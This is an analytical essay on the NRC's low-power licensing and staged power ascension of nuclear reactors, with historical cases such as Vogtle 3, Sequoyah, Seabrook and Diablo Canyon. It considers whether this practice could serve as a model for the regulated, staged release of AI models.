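# Low-power licenses and staged power increases at nuclear reactors as a model for releasing AI systems

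## How a reactor is licensed and started, and what is being compared

For decades, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors in the United States, has had new plants run at no more than about 5 percent of full power before going higher. The plants then go through a series of tests as they increase to full power. Since 2019, developers of artificial intelligence have done something that looks similar, usually called staged release. They have opened some new models to a small group of users first and to larger groups later, or have lifted restrictions one after another.

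Following the reactor model, a public regulator could perhaps hold a powerful AI model at one level of release and allow the next only when test results justify it. Whether that would work depends a good deal on the details of the nuclear practice. The NRC itself decides at only a few points whether a reactor may move to the next stage, and the plant's own staff normally make the other decisions.

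### Inside the reactor

A power reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, which produces steam that drives a turbine. According to *The Fission Process and Heat Production*, a chapter of the NRC's manual on reactors, a uranium-235 atom that absorbs a neutron becomes uranium-236, which is so unstable that about 80 percent of such atoms split. Each split, called a fission, releases a tiny amount of heat and two or three neutrons that can split more atoms. Some neutrons always leak out of the core or get absorbed by steel, water and other materials. A reactor is critical when just enough neutrons remain for each fission to cause one more, which keeps the chain reaction going at a steady rate.

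Criticality is the normal condition of a running reactor, although the word sounds like an emergency. A reactor can be critical while producing almost no heat or the most heat its license allows. Low-power testing is possible because operators can start a chain reaction and keep it very small.

Operators control a reactor's power mainly with control rods, which contain material that absorbs neutrons. Pushing the rods into the core leaves fewer neutrons to cause fission, so power falls. Pulling them out raises it. The cooling water also affects power because it slows neutrons, which makes uranium-235 more likely to absorb them. Hotter water is less dense and slows fewer neutrons, so a rise in temperature tends to reduce power. If the plant nears an operating limit, the protection system drives the rods into the core within two to four seconds. Engineers call this a scram, or a trip.

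A scram stops the chain reaction, but the fuel continues to produce heat. Fission leaves behind smaller atoms, called fission products, most of which are highly radioactive and release energy as they decay. The NRC's *Full-Text Glossary* calls this decay heat. Without cooling after shutdown, it can damage the fuel. The fuel pellets, the metal tubes that enclose them (the cladding), the sealed cooling system, and the containment building separate the fission products from the outside world. The cladding is at about 650 degrees Fahrenheit (340 Celsius) during normal operation at full power and can fail above 1,800 degrees Fahrenheit (980 Celsius).

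An accident could release the radioactive material that has built up in the fuel, called the fission-product inventory. This inventory grows with the reactor's power and how long it has run at that power. A new reactor that has run for a few weeks at a few percent of full power holds far less of this material than the same reactor after a year at full power, and it has far less decay heat to remove.

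Rated power is the most heat the core may produce in steady operation. The NRC's *Combined License Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Unit 3* sets it at 3,400 megawatts of heat for Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Low power, at 5 percent of that, is still 170 megawatts.

### Two licenses and six stages

According to *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* (Lutz and White, 2024), a guide from a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, 92 of the 94 commercial power reactors running in the United States in 2024 were licensed in two steps. The company first applies for a construction permit, submitting a preliminary safety analysis that covers the proposed design, the site and the accidents it has considered. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review the analysis, then an independent expert committee reviews it, and the NRC's commissioners vote after a hearing. The permit allows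 the company to build the plant but not to run it.

When construction is largely finished, the company applies for an operating license. The application must describe the plant as built, its operating procedures, its emergency plans and the technical limits within which it will run. A public hearing is mandatory for the construction permit, but the NRC holds one for the operating license only if someone whose interests are at stake asks for it, according to its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. This two-step process lets a company start building before it has completed the design. It also lets an objector challenge the license when the plant is nearly complete, and Lutz and White count the resulting delay among the weaknesses of the process.

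The NRC later split this second step in two. A low-power license lets the owner load fuel and test the reactor at up to about 5 percent of rated power, and a full-power license then allows operation up to 100 percent. In 1989 the agency added an alternative, the combined license, which covers both construction and operation. Vogtle 3 and 4, the two reactors missing from the count of 92, hold combined licenses. Before such a plant may operate, the NRC must verify that it meets the acceptance criteria set in its license.

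The stages of a plant's first startup come in the same order whichever license it holds. NRC staff define most of these stages in their guidance to plant owners, *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013).

1. Preoperational tests. The plant is complete but has no fuel in the reactor. Staff check that pumps, valves, cooling and safety systems perform as the designers intended.
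2. Fuel loading. Workers put the uranium fuel into the reactor vessel and run further checks with the chain reaction still off.
3. First criticality. Operators let the chain reaction sustain itself for the first time, at very little power.
4. Low-power tests. The reactor stays at or below about 5 percent. At Vogtle 3 these included a test of natural circulation, in which cooling water moves through the core without pumps.
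5. Power ascension. The plant climbs toward full power, with tests at set levels on the way.
6. Commercial operation. The unit enters regular service.

Owners have typically scheduled at least nine months for preoperational tests and three for the period from fuel loading to the end of testing. That second period took longer at Vogtle 3. Nuclear News reported on 14 October 2022 that fuel loading had begun (*Vogtle-3 fuel load has begun*, 2022). After the unit first reached 100 percent power, its owners still expected it to enter service in June 2023, according to Southern Company's *Vogtle Unit 3 reaches 100 percent energy output for the first time*. The operator's letter reporting the end of power ascension testing is dated 28 July 2023.

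NRC guidance says owners should order the startup tests so that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. It also says they should keep power production low while they look for faults, because a fault in the design or construction is easier to repair when few fission products have accumulated. However, low-power tests cannot show how the main steam valves behave at high flow or how the plant responds when the turbine suddenly loses its full load.

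### What an AI developer releases

The AI models discussed here are computer programs whose behavior comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called weights, and very little from rules that programmers wrote. During training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and decline certain requests. Developers don't design the resulting abilities one at a time, so they often learn what a model can do only by trying it. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable of its time.

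Evaluation means trying out an AI model in an organized way. Testers may measure whether the model can find exploitable flaws in software, whether it will give useful help to someone making a weapon, or whether it stays within its user's instructions. These tests are less exact than reactor tests, in which plant engineers calculate a prediction and check whether the measured value falls close enough to it. Evaluators of AI models seldom have such a prediction, and a poor score can mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out.

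Safeguards are measures that limit the harm a model can do with the abilities it has. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for misuse, and protect the weights from theft.

How much of this control a developer keeps after release depends on how it releases the model. If it keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet, it can cap the number of requests, tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, anyone with some skill can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Staged release in the full sense is therefore possible only for models that stay on a company's servers. A regulator could delay publication of the weights or require a long trial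 on the company's servers first, but after publication there is no later stage to hold back.

### Usage steps and capability steps

An AI system can "go up a level" in two ways. In a usage step, the developer keeps the same model weights but admits more users, raises the amount each may use, or grants the model wider permissions, such as sending a customer's email instead of only drafting it. In a capability step, the developer moves to a stronger model, either through more training or by adding tools that let an existing model do what it could not do before.

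So there are two questions about regulators. Could a regulator limit the use of a given model until experience at that level justifies wider use? And could it hold developers to a given level of capability until results justify a stronger model?

A usage step gives more people access to the same model, so everything learned from the smaller group is about the model the larger group will use. A month with ten thousand users helps predict what will happen with a hundred thousand. Rare forms of misuse may not turn up in the small group, though, and a person planning an attack might not be admitted to it or might wait for wider access. These gaps are familiar from reactor testing, where engineers can test some steam valves only at high flow.

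When a developer moves to a more capable model, a year without incidents on the old model is weak evidence that the new model's added abilities are safe. A model can also be dangerous before it has any customers. Thieves may steal the weights, the developer's staff may misuse the model, or the model may cause damage while doing internal work for the company. Limiting the number of outside users does not reduce these risks.

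Power ascension, in which the same reactor and core produce increasing heat, is the counterpart of a usage step. A capability step is closer to a change of design, which American rules treat separately. Smooth operation at a water-cooled plant does not show that a sodium-cooled one is safe. Lutz and White explain that a company whose commercial reactor differs significantly from the water-cooled designs licensed before 1997 must demonstrate its safety features through analysis, test programs, operating experience or a combination of these. The company may instead build a prototype, and the NRC can then impose extra conditions on the site, equipment and operation during testing.

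In practice the two steps are not always separate. When a developer replaces the model behind a popular product, millions of people may receive a stronger model on the same day, which is a capability step taken at full use. It can also be unclear whether a change adds a permission or a tool. Letting a model run the code it writes might count as either, depending on whether it only saves the user effort or lets the model do things it otherwise could not. A regulator would have to rule on such cases, and it would be safer to treat doubtful ones as capability steps, because those require new tests.

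### Who lifts the hold

A hold point is a stage that nobody may pass until named people have approved the test results. At a regulator-released hold, only the regulator can give that approval. At a self-released hold, the plant operator or AI developer approves the results itself. A company that tries a new model on a few hundred customers, looks at the results and then opens it to everyone has lifted a self-released hold.

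Vogtle 3 had holds of both sorts. The operator, Southern Nuclear, received its combined license in February 2012 (NRC, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3*). It could build the plant and store fuel on the site, but it could not use the fuel in the reactor until the NRC had found every acceptance criterion met. This regulator-released hold lasted more than ten years. NRC staff reviewed the company's reports of completed inspections and tests and did their own inspections (Federal Register, 2022). They made the finding on 3 August 2022. Andrea Veil, who directed the NRC's reactor office, said in the announcement that the agency had "independently verified" the construction (NRC, 2022).

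No later stage needed another such finding. Georgia Power, in *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step*, told the public that the operator could now load fuel and begin the startup sequence without another finding. The step above 5 percent power was one of the later holds that the operator could release itself. Under the NRC license, Southern Nuclear ran the listed low-power tests, compared the results with the predicted range or otherwise confirmed that the systems worked as intended, and notified the agency in writing. The right to go higher took effect when the company submitted the notice, so it did not have to wait for a reply. The step from testing to ordinary full-power operation worked the same way, and the company gave notice in a July 2023 letter, Coleman (2023), *Combined License (COL) License Condition 2.D.(5)(d) Completion of Power Ascension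 Tests*.

The NRC's resident inspectors worked at the site throughout fuel loading and startup. The company had to report any breach of the startup conditions within 24 hours, and the license remained subject to any orders the agency issued.

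## Why the NRC came to license operation at 5 percent power, 1970 to 1988

The 5 percent limit in Vogtle 3's license grew out of efforts to reduce licensing delays. Under the two-step process, a finished plant could stand idle while opponents contested its operating license, so regulators and Congress looked for ways to let some work start earlier. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC also began using low-power operation to train crews and run extra tests. In 1982 it first put into its rules the general argument that a reactor at 5 percent power is much safer than one at full power. It had to defend that argument in 1988, when opponents of a plant in New Hampshire challenged it.

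### Testing while a hearing continues

The oldest of these rules, section 50.57(c) of the federal regulations on energy, dates from March 1970, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, still licensed reactors. It is still in force, and its current wording is in the eCFR's *Issuance of operating license*. A company whose license is before a hearing may ask for permission to conduct low-power testing, defined here as testing at no more than 1 percent of full power, and "further operations short of full power operation," for which the regulation gives no percentage. The 5 percent licenses of the 1980s fall under this second phrase.

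The company files its request with the hearing's presiding officer. If someone opposes it, the presiding officer must first resolve any dispute over the ordinary requirements for an operating license, such as whether construction is substantially complete and whether the plant can run without endangering the public. The head of the NRC's reactor office decides the rest. If nobody objects, the reactor office makes the whole decision.

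Opponents have a right to be heard, but only on points relevant to the operation the company has asked for. This restriction matters as much as the power limit. A town that doubts its roads could carry an evacuation after a full-power accident has to show why that matters at 1 percent power. If it can't, the company gets its test license, and the dispute over the roads continues while the reactor runs.

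Congress opened another route in June 1972, when *Public Law 92-307* (1972) added section 192 to the Atomic Energy Act. This section let the Commission issue a temporary operating license before it had finished with the permanent one. The Commission still had to hold a quick hearing on the temporary license, after ten days' notice. It also had to find that the electricity was essential to a reliable supply, and the company had to promise not to retire any of its existing power stations because the new one was available. The law set no limit on reactor power. Its purpose was to prevent electricity shortages, and a reactor at 5 percent power would have done almost nothing to prevent them. The authority expired on 30 October 1973.

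Congress returned to the idea of interim licenses after Three Mile Island, when hearings again threatened to delay finished plants. Environmental Law Reporter (1981) described bills in both houses that would let the NRC issue these licenses before it had held or completed the hearings. In January 1983 Congress rewrote section 192 along these lines. Under the new text, which is still in the U.S. Code as *Temporary operating license*, a company's first request could be for no more than 5 percent of rated power. After receiving that license, the company could ask the NRC to amend it to allow operation "in staged increases at specific power levels," which the NRC would choose.

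For each increase, the company had to file sworn statements of the facts that justified the higher power level. The NRC had to publish a notice, and anyone could respond within thirty days. Before approving the increase, the NRC had to find that the plant met every legal requirement apart from the unfinished hearing, that the public would be adequately protected at the new level, and that a refusal would delay the plant. It then had to send its reasons to House and Senate committees, and objectors could challenge the decision in court. The NRC explained in a notice that a company could not apply until the agency's staff had issued its safety and environmental reviews and the independent expert committee had given its views.

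Under this scheme, a plant had to hold at set power levels above 5 percent until the NRC let it continue, a decision that ordinary licensing leaves to the plant's own staff. The scheme lasted less than a year. Nunzio Palladino, the NRC's chairman, told a questioner that the projected delay to new plants was zero by the time the House and Senate agreed on the bill. The authority to issue these licenses expired on 31 December 1983. The older rule from 1970 remained, and by then the NRC had its own reasons for using it.

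### After Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The NRC shifted its technical staff to work on the plants already running. It decided to pause licensing until it had largely finished assessing the accident and had begun improvements, according to its *Licensing Requirements for Pending Applications for Construction Permits and Manufacturing License*.

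Several plants were almost ready to load fuel, including the Tennessee Valley Authority's Sequoyah 1 in Tennessee, a reactor designed to produce 3,411 megawatts of heat. The TVA proposed to run it at low power for a time to train operators and collect data on how a plant behaves when things go wrong. In December 1979 the NRC's outside expert committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, backed the plan in *Interim Low Power Operation of Sequoyah Nuclear Power Plant, Unit 1* (1979). Although the committee had not finished reviewing the plant for full power, it found reasonable assurance that Sequoyah could run at up to about 5 percent power "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public."

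Sequoyah's owner proposed nine tests, most of them on natural circulation. When the pumps are off, hot water should rise out of the core, cool in the steam generators and sink back. At Three Mile Island the operators had shut off the main pumps and expected this to happen, but steam in the pipes blocked the flow. The Sequoyah crews would try it after a simulated loss of outside power, at reduced pressure, and with the water initially still.

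Low power suits such tests. A reactor held at 3 percent power makes roughly as much heat as one that shut down from full power a minute or two earlier. A crew can therefore practice cooling a core as if it had just shut down, while the fuel holds very little decay heat, and can end the exercise at any moment by dropping the control rods.

Meanwhile the NRC was deciding what else to require of new plants. In 1980 it published *TMI-Related Requirements for New Operating Licenses* (NUREG-0694), which divided the work into requirements a company had to meet before loading fuel and testing at low power, requirements it had to meet before going to full power, tasks for the NRC itself, and items with fixed dates. Some subjects had requirements at both the low-power and full-power stages.

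| Subject | Before fuel loading and low-power tests | Before full power |
|---|---|---|
| Special low-power tests | Commit to a program, approved by the NRC, at no more than 5 percent | Complete the program |
| Training for an accident that damages the core | Develop the training | Finish training all operating staff |
| Reactor maker's check of procedures | Low-power test procedures | Power-ascension and emergency procedures |
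| Backup water supply to the steam generators | Automatic start, and a flow gauge in the control room | Reliability analysis, and changes where it shows a need |
| Measuring radioactivity after an accident | A way to estimate releases if the instruments go off the scale | A review of the plant's ability to sample its cooling water and containment air |

The first stage mainly concerned people and basic instruments. Every shift needed a technical advisor who could reach the control room within ten minutes. Operators faced a new written examination with a pass mark of 80 percent, although the NRC excused the first few crews from retaking it and held them only to the new mark. The control room also needed a direct indication of whether a relief valve was open, which the operators at Three Mile Island had lacked. Much of the second stage dealt with a core that had already begun to fail, with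 requirements such as vents to let gas out of the reactor vessel and shielding so that workers could still reach vital equipment.

NRC teams had taken an early version of the list, with about 50 items, to four plants that were waiting for licenses and four that were already running, and asked the operators whether any item would make their plant less safe. They concluded that no single item would, but that all of them together might pull engineers away from routine safety work. The NRC dropped four items after these visits and twelve more after further review.

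On 7 February 1980 the commissioners approved the list as necessary for a full-power license, but did not call it sufficient. They accepted the first stage as a good enough basis for low power, and Sequoyah, Salem 2 in New Jersey and North Anna 2 in Virginia received licenses limited to fuel loading and low-power testing. In June the commissioners declared the completed list both necessary and sufficient, and in December they replaced it with a longer document, NUREG-0737.

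The split was partly a stopgap for plants delayed by the pause. The NRC staff had planned to review later applicants only once, against one combined list. The NRC kept issuing low-power licenses anyway, largely because of its new emergency planning rules.

### The three-part safety argument

In August 1980 the NRC issued much stricter emergency planning rules. A plant now needed workable plans for the people living around it as well as for its own workers, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would judge the state and local plans. The NRC had not considered how the rules would affect low-power operation. If they applied in full, a company could not even load fuel until the surrounding towns had acceptable plans.

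In December 1981 the NRC proposed to let a company test a reactor at up to 5 percent power with only its onsite emergency plan approved. A companion proposal removed the full-scale emergency exercise from the licensing decision but still required the plant to hold one before going above 5 percent. In *Final Amendment to 10 CFR Part 50 and to Appendix E* (1982), William Dircks, who ran the NRC's staff, counted 43 letters against the low-power proposal and 18 for it. He recommended the changes to the commissioners, though he told them that a significant part of the public thought the changes would harm its safety.

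The commissioners agreed, and the NRC (1982) published the rule in July with three reasons why low power is safer:

1. The fission-product inventory is much smaller, because the reactor has run at little power and for a short time.
2. The systems that cope with accidents have far less to do.
3. The operators have much longer to find the cause of an accident and deal with it. Even in an unlikely sequence that ended with fission products escaping into the containment building, the commissioners expected at least ten hours in which to protect people nearby.

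A footnote cited staff studies of several plants, including Diablo Canyon and San Onofre in California, that put the risk at low power several orders of magnitude below the risk at full power. When a Washington lawyer asked that summer for the documents behind the rule, the NRC listed 22, including the transcript of a February 1980 meeting on this comparison. It withheld staff memos to the commissioners about low-power licenses for two plants. The NRC had therefore made the argument for individual plants before it adopted a general rule.

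Commissioner Victor Gilinsky voted no. He wanted some offsite preparation before low-power operation, especially if a plant might run at low power for an extended period, and he thought planning for full power "should not be a hurried last-minute affair." His colleague John Ahearne answered that the onsite review would necessarily cover some offsite matters, such as agreements with local fire and police departments.

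The 1982 rule required no review of offsite planning, but in the explanation published with it, the NRC promised to check several offsite items, including a means of quickly warning the public. This inconsistency came to light in 1988, when an appeal board in the licensing case over the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire ruled on whether the company needed such a warning system before low-power testing.

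The commissioners settled the question in the NRC's *Emergency Planning and Preparedness Requirements for Nuclear Power Plant Fuel Loading* (1988), which dropped the warning system requirement for low-power licenses. Under the revised section 50.47(d), the NRC had to find that the onsite plan would protect people in an emergency. It also checked seven matters that extended offsite, such as procedures for alerting state and local agencies, medical care for injured workers, and radiation monitors in use at the site. Neither the NRC nor FEMA had to judge whether the surrounding communities were ready for an emergency. The requirements for full power stayed the same. A parallel waiver for operation up to 5 percent power is still in the regulations, according to the copy that CustomsMobile last updated in August 2026.

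### Working the argument through

The 1988 rule gives a figure for each of the first two reasons. Continuous operation at 5 percent leaves about one-twentieth as much of the fission products that matter most for public health as continuous operation at full power. And ten hours after a typical pressurized-water reactor running at 5 percent loses its coolant, less than 10 gallons of water a minute would carry away the decay heat. Both figures are easy to check for a reactor of 3,400 megawatts, the size of Vogtle 3, that runs for three weeks at 5 percent, or 170 megawatts. The NRC expected a plant to spend "at most a few weeks" near that level.

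Two fission products show the range. Iodine-131 escapes easily from damaged fuel and collects in the thyroid gland, and half of it decays every 8 days. Cesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years and can contaminate land for decades. A reactor at steady power makes each of them at a constant rate, while a fixed fraction of what has already built up decays each day. After a time t, the amount in the core is proportional to

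P × (1 − e^(−λt)), where P is the power and λ = 0.693 ÷ half-life.

Iodine-131 has a half-life of 8.02 days, so its decay constant λ is 0.693 ÷ 8.02, or 0.0864 per day. After three weeks at 5 percent power, the amount in the core is 0.05 × (1 − e^(−0.0864 × 21)) = 0.05 × 0.837 = 0.042, or about 1/24, of the steady level it reaches at full power.

Cesium decays so slowly that the amount in the core is roughly proportional to the days of full-power operation. Three weeks at 5 percent power equals 1.05 days at full power, compared with about 548 days in an 18-month run, a ratio of 1/521. The formula, which accounts for decay, gives 1/513. A plant in its later years holds even more cesium because some of its fuel stays in the core for several runs.

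For decay heat, engineers have long used an approximation named after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner. If a reactor has run at power P for T seconds, then t seconds after shutdown it gives off about

0.0622 × P × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)].

Ten hours (36,000 seconds) after shutdown, the formula gives decay heat of 0.0622 × 170 × (0.1227 − 0.0558), or 0.71 megawatts, for a reactor that ran for three weeks at 170 megawatts, and 0.0622 × 3,400 × (0.1227 − 0.0292), or 19.8 megawatts, for one that ran for 18 months at 3,400 megawatts. The approximation can be off by about a quarter, but most of the error affects both results alike.

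| | Three weeks at 5 percent | 18 months at full power | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 (full-power equilibrium = 1) | 0.042 | 1 | 1/24 |
| Cesium-137 (18 months at full power = 1) | 0.0019 | 1 | about 1/520 |
| Decay heat 10 hours after shutdown | 0.7 MW | 20 MW | 1/28 |
| Water needed to boil that heat away | 4 gallons a minute | 120 gallons a minute | 1/28 |

The last row is a check on the NRC's second figure, "less than 10" gallons a minute. Warming a kilogram of water from room temperature and boiling it off takes about 2.6 megajoules, so removing 0.71 megawatts of heat takes about 4 gallons a minute. A core that had run at 5 percent power for 18 months would need about 6, which is still well below 10.

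The same arithmetic helps explain the ten hours. In the first ten hours after shutdown, decay heat from the low-power core could boil away about 14 metric tons of water, compared with about 365 for the full-power core. The water around the fuel therefore lasts far longer at low power, and a small pump can replace what boils off. The NRC also pointed out that most requirements for safety equipment are the same at 5 percent power as at 100 percent, so a plant at low power has cooling systems built for full power.

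The inventory figure needs more care. The factor of 20 is right for iodine, and the short run improves it only slightly, to 24. For cesium the short run does most of the work. So a few weeks at 5 percent almost removes the danger of long-lasting contamination, while the danger from iodine in the first days of an accident falls to about what a 140-megawatt reactor would pose after months at full power. (An AI model has no such slow build-up: its abilities are all there on the first day of use.)

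Neither ratio reaches the "several orders of magnitude" in the 1982 footnote, at least for iodine. The rest of the reduction in risk has to come from a lower chance that the fuel melts and its contents escape. That is plausible because the reactor needs little cooling at low power and the warning time is long, but the rule doesn't estimate the probability. The calculations are in the studies of individual plants.

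### The objections of 1988

The 1988 proposal drew nearly 1,700 comments, about two to one in favor. Victor Stello, Dircks's successor as head of the NRC's staff, reported in *Final Rule on Emergency Planning and Preparedness Requirements for Nuclear Power Plant* (1988) that most people on both sides were really writing about Seabrook. The supporters were mainly private citizens who wanted the finished plant to run. About 500 of the opponents sent form letters from the towns around the plant, and Senators Kerry and Humphrey and Representative Markey also objected. Stello's staff sorted the opposing arguments into fifteen objections and drafted an answer to each.

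Several opponents objected that the safety analysis assumed a short run but the rule set no time limit. The NRC answered that crews do many of the tests below 1 percent and finish the ones at 3 to 4 percent in a day or two, and that staying at 5 percent longer than necessary would not be economical. It also stated that the licenses would cover only fuel loading, testing and training. This answer is mostly convincing, although the regulation still sets no time limit. A three-month run at 5 percent would weaken the safety argument but not defeat it, because the reactor's iodine would rise only from 1/24 to 1/20 of the full-power level, and its cesium from about 1/520 to about 1/120 of what 18 months at full power leaves.

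#### New crews and hidden defects

Other opponents argued that a new plant is more dangerous because its operators are inexperienced and nobody has yet found its defects. They added that at 5 percent power the core builds up a substantial amount of the most harmful fission products within eight to forty days. The NRC agreed that some of these products accumulate, that operators have less experience and that undiscovered defects are more likely. It replied that the three factors outweigh these risks.

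At 5 percent power, iodine builds up to only a twentieth of its full-power level, so the opponents' conclusion doesn't follow, though they were right that it reaches half of its final level in eight days and 97 percent in forty. Nor are new crews a reason to skip low power. Every plant has to go through a period with inexperienced operators and unknown faults, and it is better to do so with 0.7 megawatts of decay heat in the fuel than with 20. The objection does show that the risk at low power is above zero, and the NRC acknowledged this in the 1988 rule. Without a warning system and a tested offsite plan, it wrote, there "obviously cannot be the same kind of reasonable assurance" of protection if a release did occur. In the published version, the commissioners added to this passage of Stello's draft that such an accident was extremely unlikely.

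Opponents also raised a less prominent objection that was harder to answer. In 1982 the NRC had kept emergency planning for research reactors, which are usually far smaller than power plants, and opponents asked why a large reactor at 5 percent power should get easier treatment. The draft reply was that the NRC decides these cases one by one, and that research reactors under 50 megawatts have not needed offsite plans. Above 50 megawatts, however, the NRC's guidance called for considering fuller planning, and 5 percent of a large power reactor's output is about 170 megawatts. The 1982 rule contained a better defense, which was that power reactors have strong containment buildings that research reactors lack, and that research reactors often stand in crowded places. That difference is real, but it is a reason to trust the containment rather than the low power.

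#### Disabled safety systems and Chernobyl

Some low-power tests require the crew to switch off safety systems, because the crew can't learn how a plant behaves without its pumps while the pumps are running. Opponents said this made testing riskier than ordinary full-power operation. The NRC replied that the reactor holds little heat and radioactive material, that crews have several ways to remove the heat, and that they follow special procedures under close watch. This reply holds for the comparison with full power. But the NRC also wrote that such tests do not put the plant at greater risk, which is too strong, because switching off a system must add some risk compared with running at the same power with the system on. The case for the tests is that the added risk is small and the knowledge is worth having.

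The objection gained force after a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986. It had been running at about 200 megawatts of heat, or 6 percent of its rated power, for a special test with its emergency cooling disconnected. Opponents asked how the NRC could still call low power safe.

The NRC answered that the two types of reactor behave differently when their water boils. At Chernobyl, graphite blocks slowed the neutrons, and the cooling water mainly absorbed them. When the water turned to steam it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the chain reaction sped up and boiled more water, an effect called a positive void coefficient. In American plants the water slows the neutrons, so boiling normally weakens the chain reaction. The NRC allowed that some American reactors can have a positive coefficient in some conditions, but said the effect is too limited to cause a significant power surge. It added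 that American control rods go in quickly and automatically and have ample capacity to shut the reactor down. Finally, the Chernobyl reactor had been running at full power before the test, so its fuel already held a large inventory of fission products.

Both parts of this answer hold for the water-cooled plants the NRC was licensing. They also show that the three-part argument assumes the reactor stays at 5 percent power, since a small inventory and low decay heat protect the public only if it does. Keeping it there depends on the physics of the core and the automatic shutdown system, because a license limit cannot physically hold the power down. A low-power license would give much less protection with a reactor that could jump from 6 percent to far beyond full power in seconds, as Chernobyl's did. In one of the low-power tests, crews measure how the chain reaction responds when the water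 warms up, which bears directly on this risk.

#### Irreversible steps and a rule for one plant

Shoreham, on Long Island, ran at low power under an NRC license in the 1980s while its owner fought over whether it would ever run at full power. Opponents of the 1988 rule said that the NRC had let the company make a clean reactor radioactive for nothing. They wanted the NRC to issue low-power licenses only when a full-power license was sure to follow. The NRC replied that this should be decided in individual cases, outside the rulemaking. It gave the same answer to a claim that low-power licensing fails the cost-benefit test in federal environmental law.

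That may be correct as procedure, but it doesn't answer the objection. The three-part argument shows that a few weeks at 5 percent power pose very little danger to the public, but not that those weeks are worthwhile if the plant never opens. Low-power operation contaminates the fuel and equipment, and someone must then pay to dispose of them, whatever is decided later. A tested plant and a trained crew are useful only if the plant goes on to operate. A regulator could require an applicant to show that a full-power license is likely before it starts up the reactor, but section 50.57(c) requires the applicant to show only that the limited operation is safe and legal.

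Opponents also claimed that the Atomic Energy Act forbids low-power testing until hearings have ended on every issue that matters for full power. The draft reply in Stello's paper cited section 50.57(c), which requires a prior hearing only on issues relevant to low power. The NRC was using its own regulation to answer a question about the statute that governs it. Congress had at least shown that it knew of the practice. In the January 1983 act that revived section 192, Congress also let the NRC license a plant without a state or local emergency plan approved by FEMA, as long as some state, local or company plan gave reasonable assurance of safety.

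The last major complaint was that the NRC had written the rule for Seabrook. In the draft reply, the staff conceded that an appeal board's decision in the Seabrook case had prompted the proposal, and that Seabrook's application was the only one the change was likely to affect soon. But they argued that the mismatch between the regulation and its explanation could cause problems for any applicant, and that an agency may settle a general question with a general rule even if the rule currently applies to only one plant. They added that rulemaking had brought in a wide range of comments.

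The legal part of this reply is sound, and the staff cited court decisions for it. The claim about comments is weaker, since Stello reported that most of them were about Seabrook. The opponents were also right that the NRC had withdrawn an assurance. In 1982 people worried that an accident during testing could cause chaos without offsite protection, and the NRC reassured them by listing offsite items it would review, including the means to warn the public. In 1988 it removed the warning system from that list while a company was in litigation over the system. The change was consistent with the safety argument, since a plant that poses little danger to its neighbors has little need for sirens. But the commissioners had already made that argument in 1982, in the same document in which they promised to review the means of warning.

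## Four contested licenses of the 1980s: Diablo Canyon, Grand Gulf, Shoreham and Seabrook

The NRC justified low-power operation by arguing that an accident at 5 percent of full power could release little radioactive material. That left open whether the low-power stage turns up problems that years of review have missed, and what happens when a plant starts up but can't move to higher power. Four plants that held low-power licenses in the 1980s provide evidence on both questions.

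### Diablo Canyon: a license suspended before fuel loading

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) built the Diablo Canyon plant on the California coast, about three miles from an undersea fault, and much of the fight over its license concerned earthquakes. On 22 September 1981 the NRC staff gave the company a license to load fuel into Unit 1 and test it at up to 5 percent power. Six days later PG&E reported a design mistake. Palladino (1983) told a House subcommittee in *Diablo Canyon Licensing Concerns* that engineers had used a drawing of Unit 2 to work out how an earthquake would shake equipment in Unit 1, although the two units are mirror images.

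PG&E had not yet loaded any fuel and promised not to until it had settled the matter. Over the next few weeks its engineers rechecked parts of the earthquake design and found more errors. NRC inspectors visited PG&E and its earthquake consultant, URS/John A. Blume and Associates, and concluded that PG&E had poorly controlled the design information passing between the two firms. On 19 November the commissioners suspended the license with immediate effect. The NRC's *Order Suspending License* (1981) states that the agency would not have issued the license in September if it had known all this.

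The low-power stage revealed no problems at Diablo Canyon. PG&E found the drawing mistake while answering a special NRC request for information. A test at 5 percent power would probably not have revealed it, because it takes an earthquake to expose a weak support.

Commissioner Thomas Roberts agreed that an outside company should recheck the design, but he dissented from the suspension. The reactor held no fuel, PG&E had promised in writing not to load any without the staff's agreement, and two NRC inspectors worked at the site. On 10 November, the NRC had told a federal court that PG&E would do nothing under the license until the agency was satisfied. Roberts thought the commissioners could have relied on PG&E's promise, added a condition to the license, or held a hearing first.

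He was right that the immediate danger was close to zero, but the suspension mattered because it put the NRC in charge of when work could resume and what evidence PG&E needed. The commissioners used that authority to give the governor of California and the plant's opponents 15 days to comment on the choice of outside reviewer and again on the review plan. Roberts objected to that too, because he thought the NRC should judge technical errors without help from parties to the dispute.

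#### What PG&E had to redo

The order covered the work PG&E had to finish before loading fuel. The outside company had to check all the safety-related work that earthquake contractors had done before June 1978. This meant reviewing their quality controls, charting how design information had moved between groups, and doing sample calculations, with a rule for enlarging the sample if it found problems. The NRC's *Diablo Canyon Unit 1* (1981), a letter of the same date from Harold Denton, who ran the agency's reactor office, listed the checks that could wait until PG&E wanted to go above 5 percent power. These covered the contractors' other work, PG&E's own design work, and contracts from 1978 onward.

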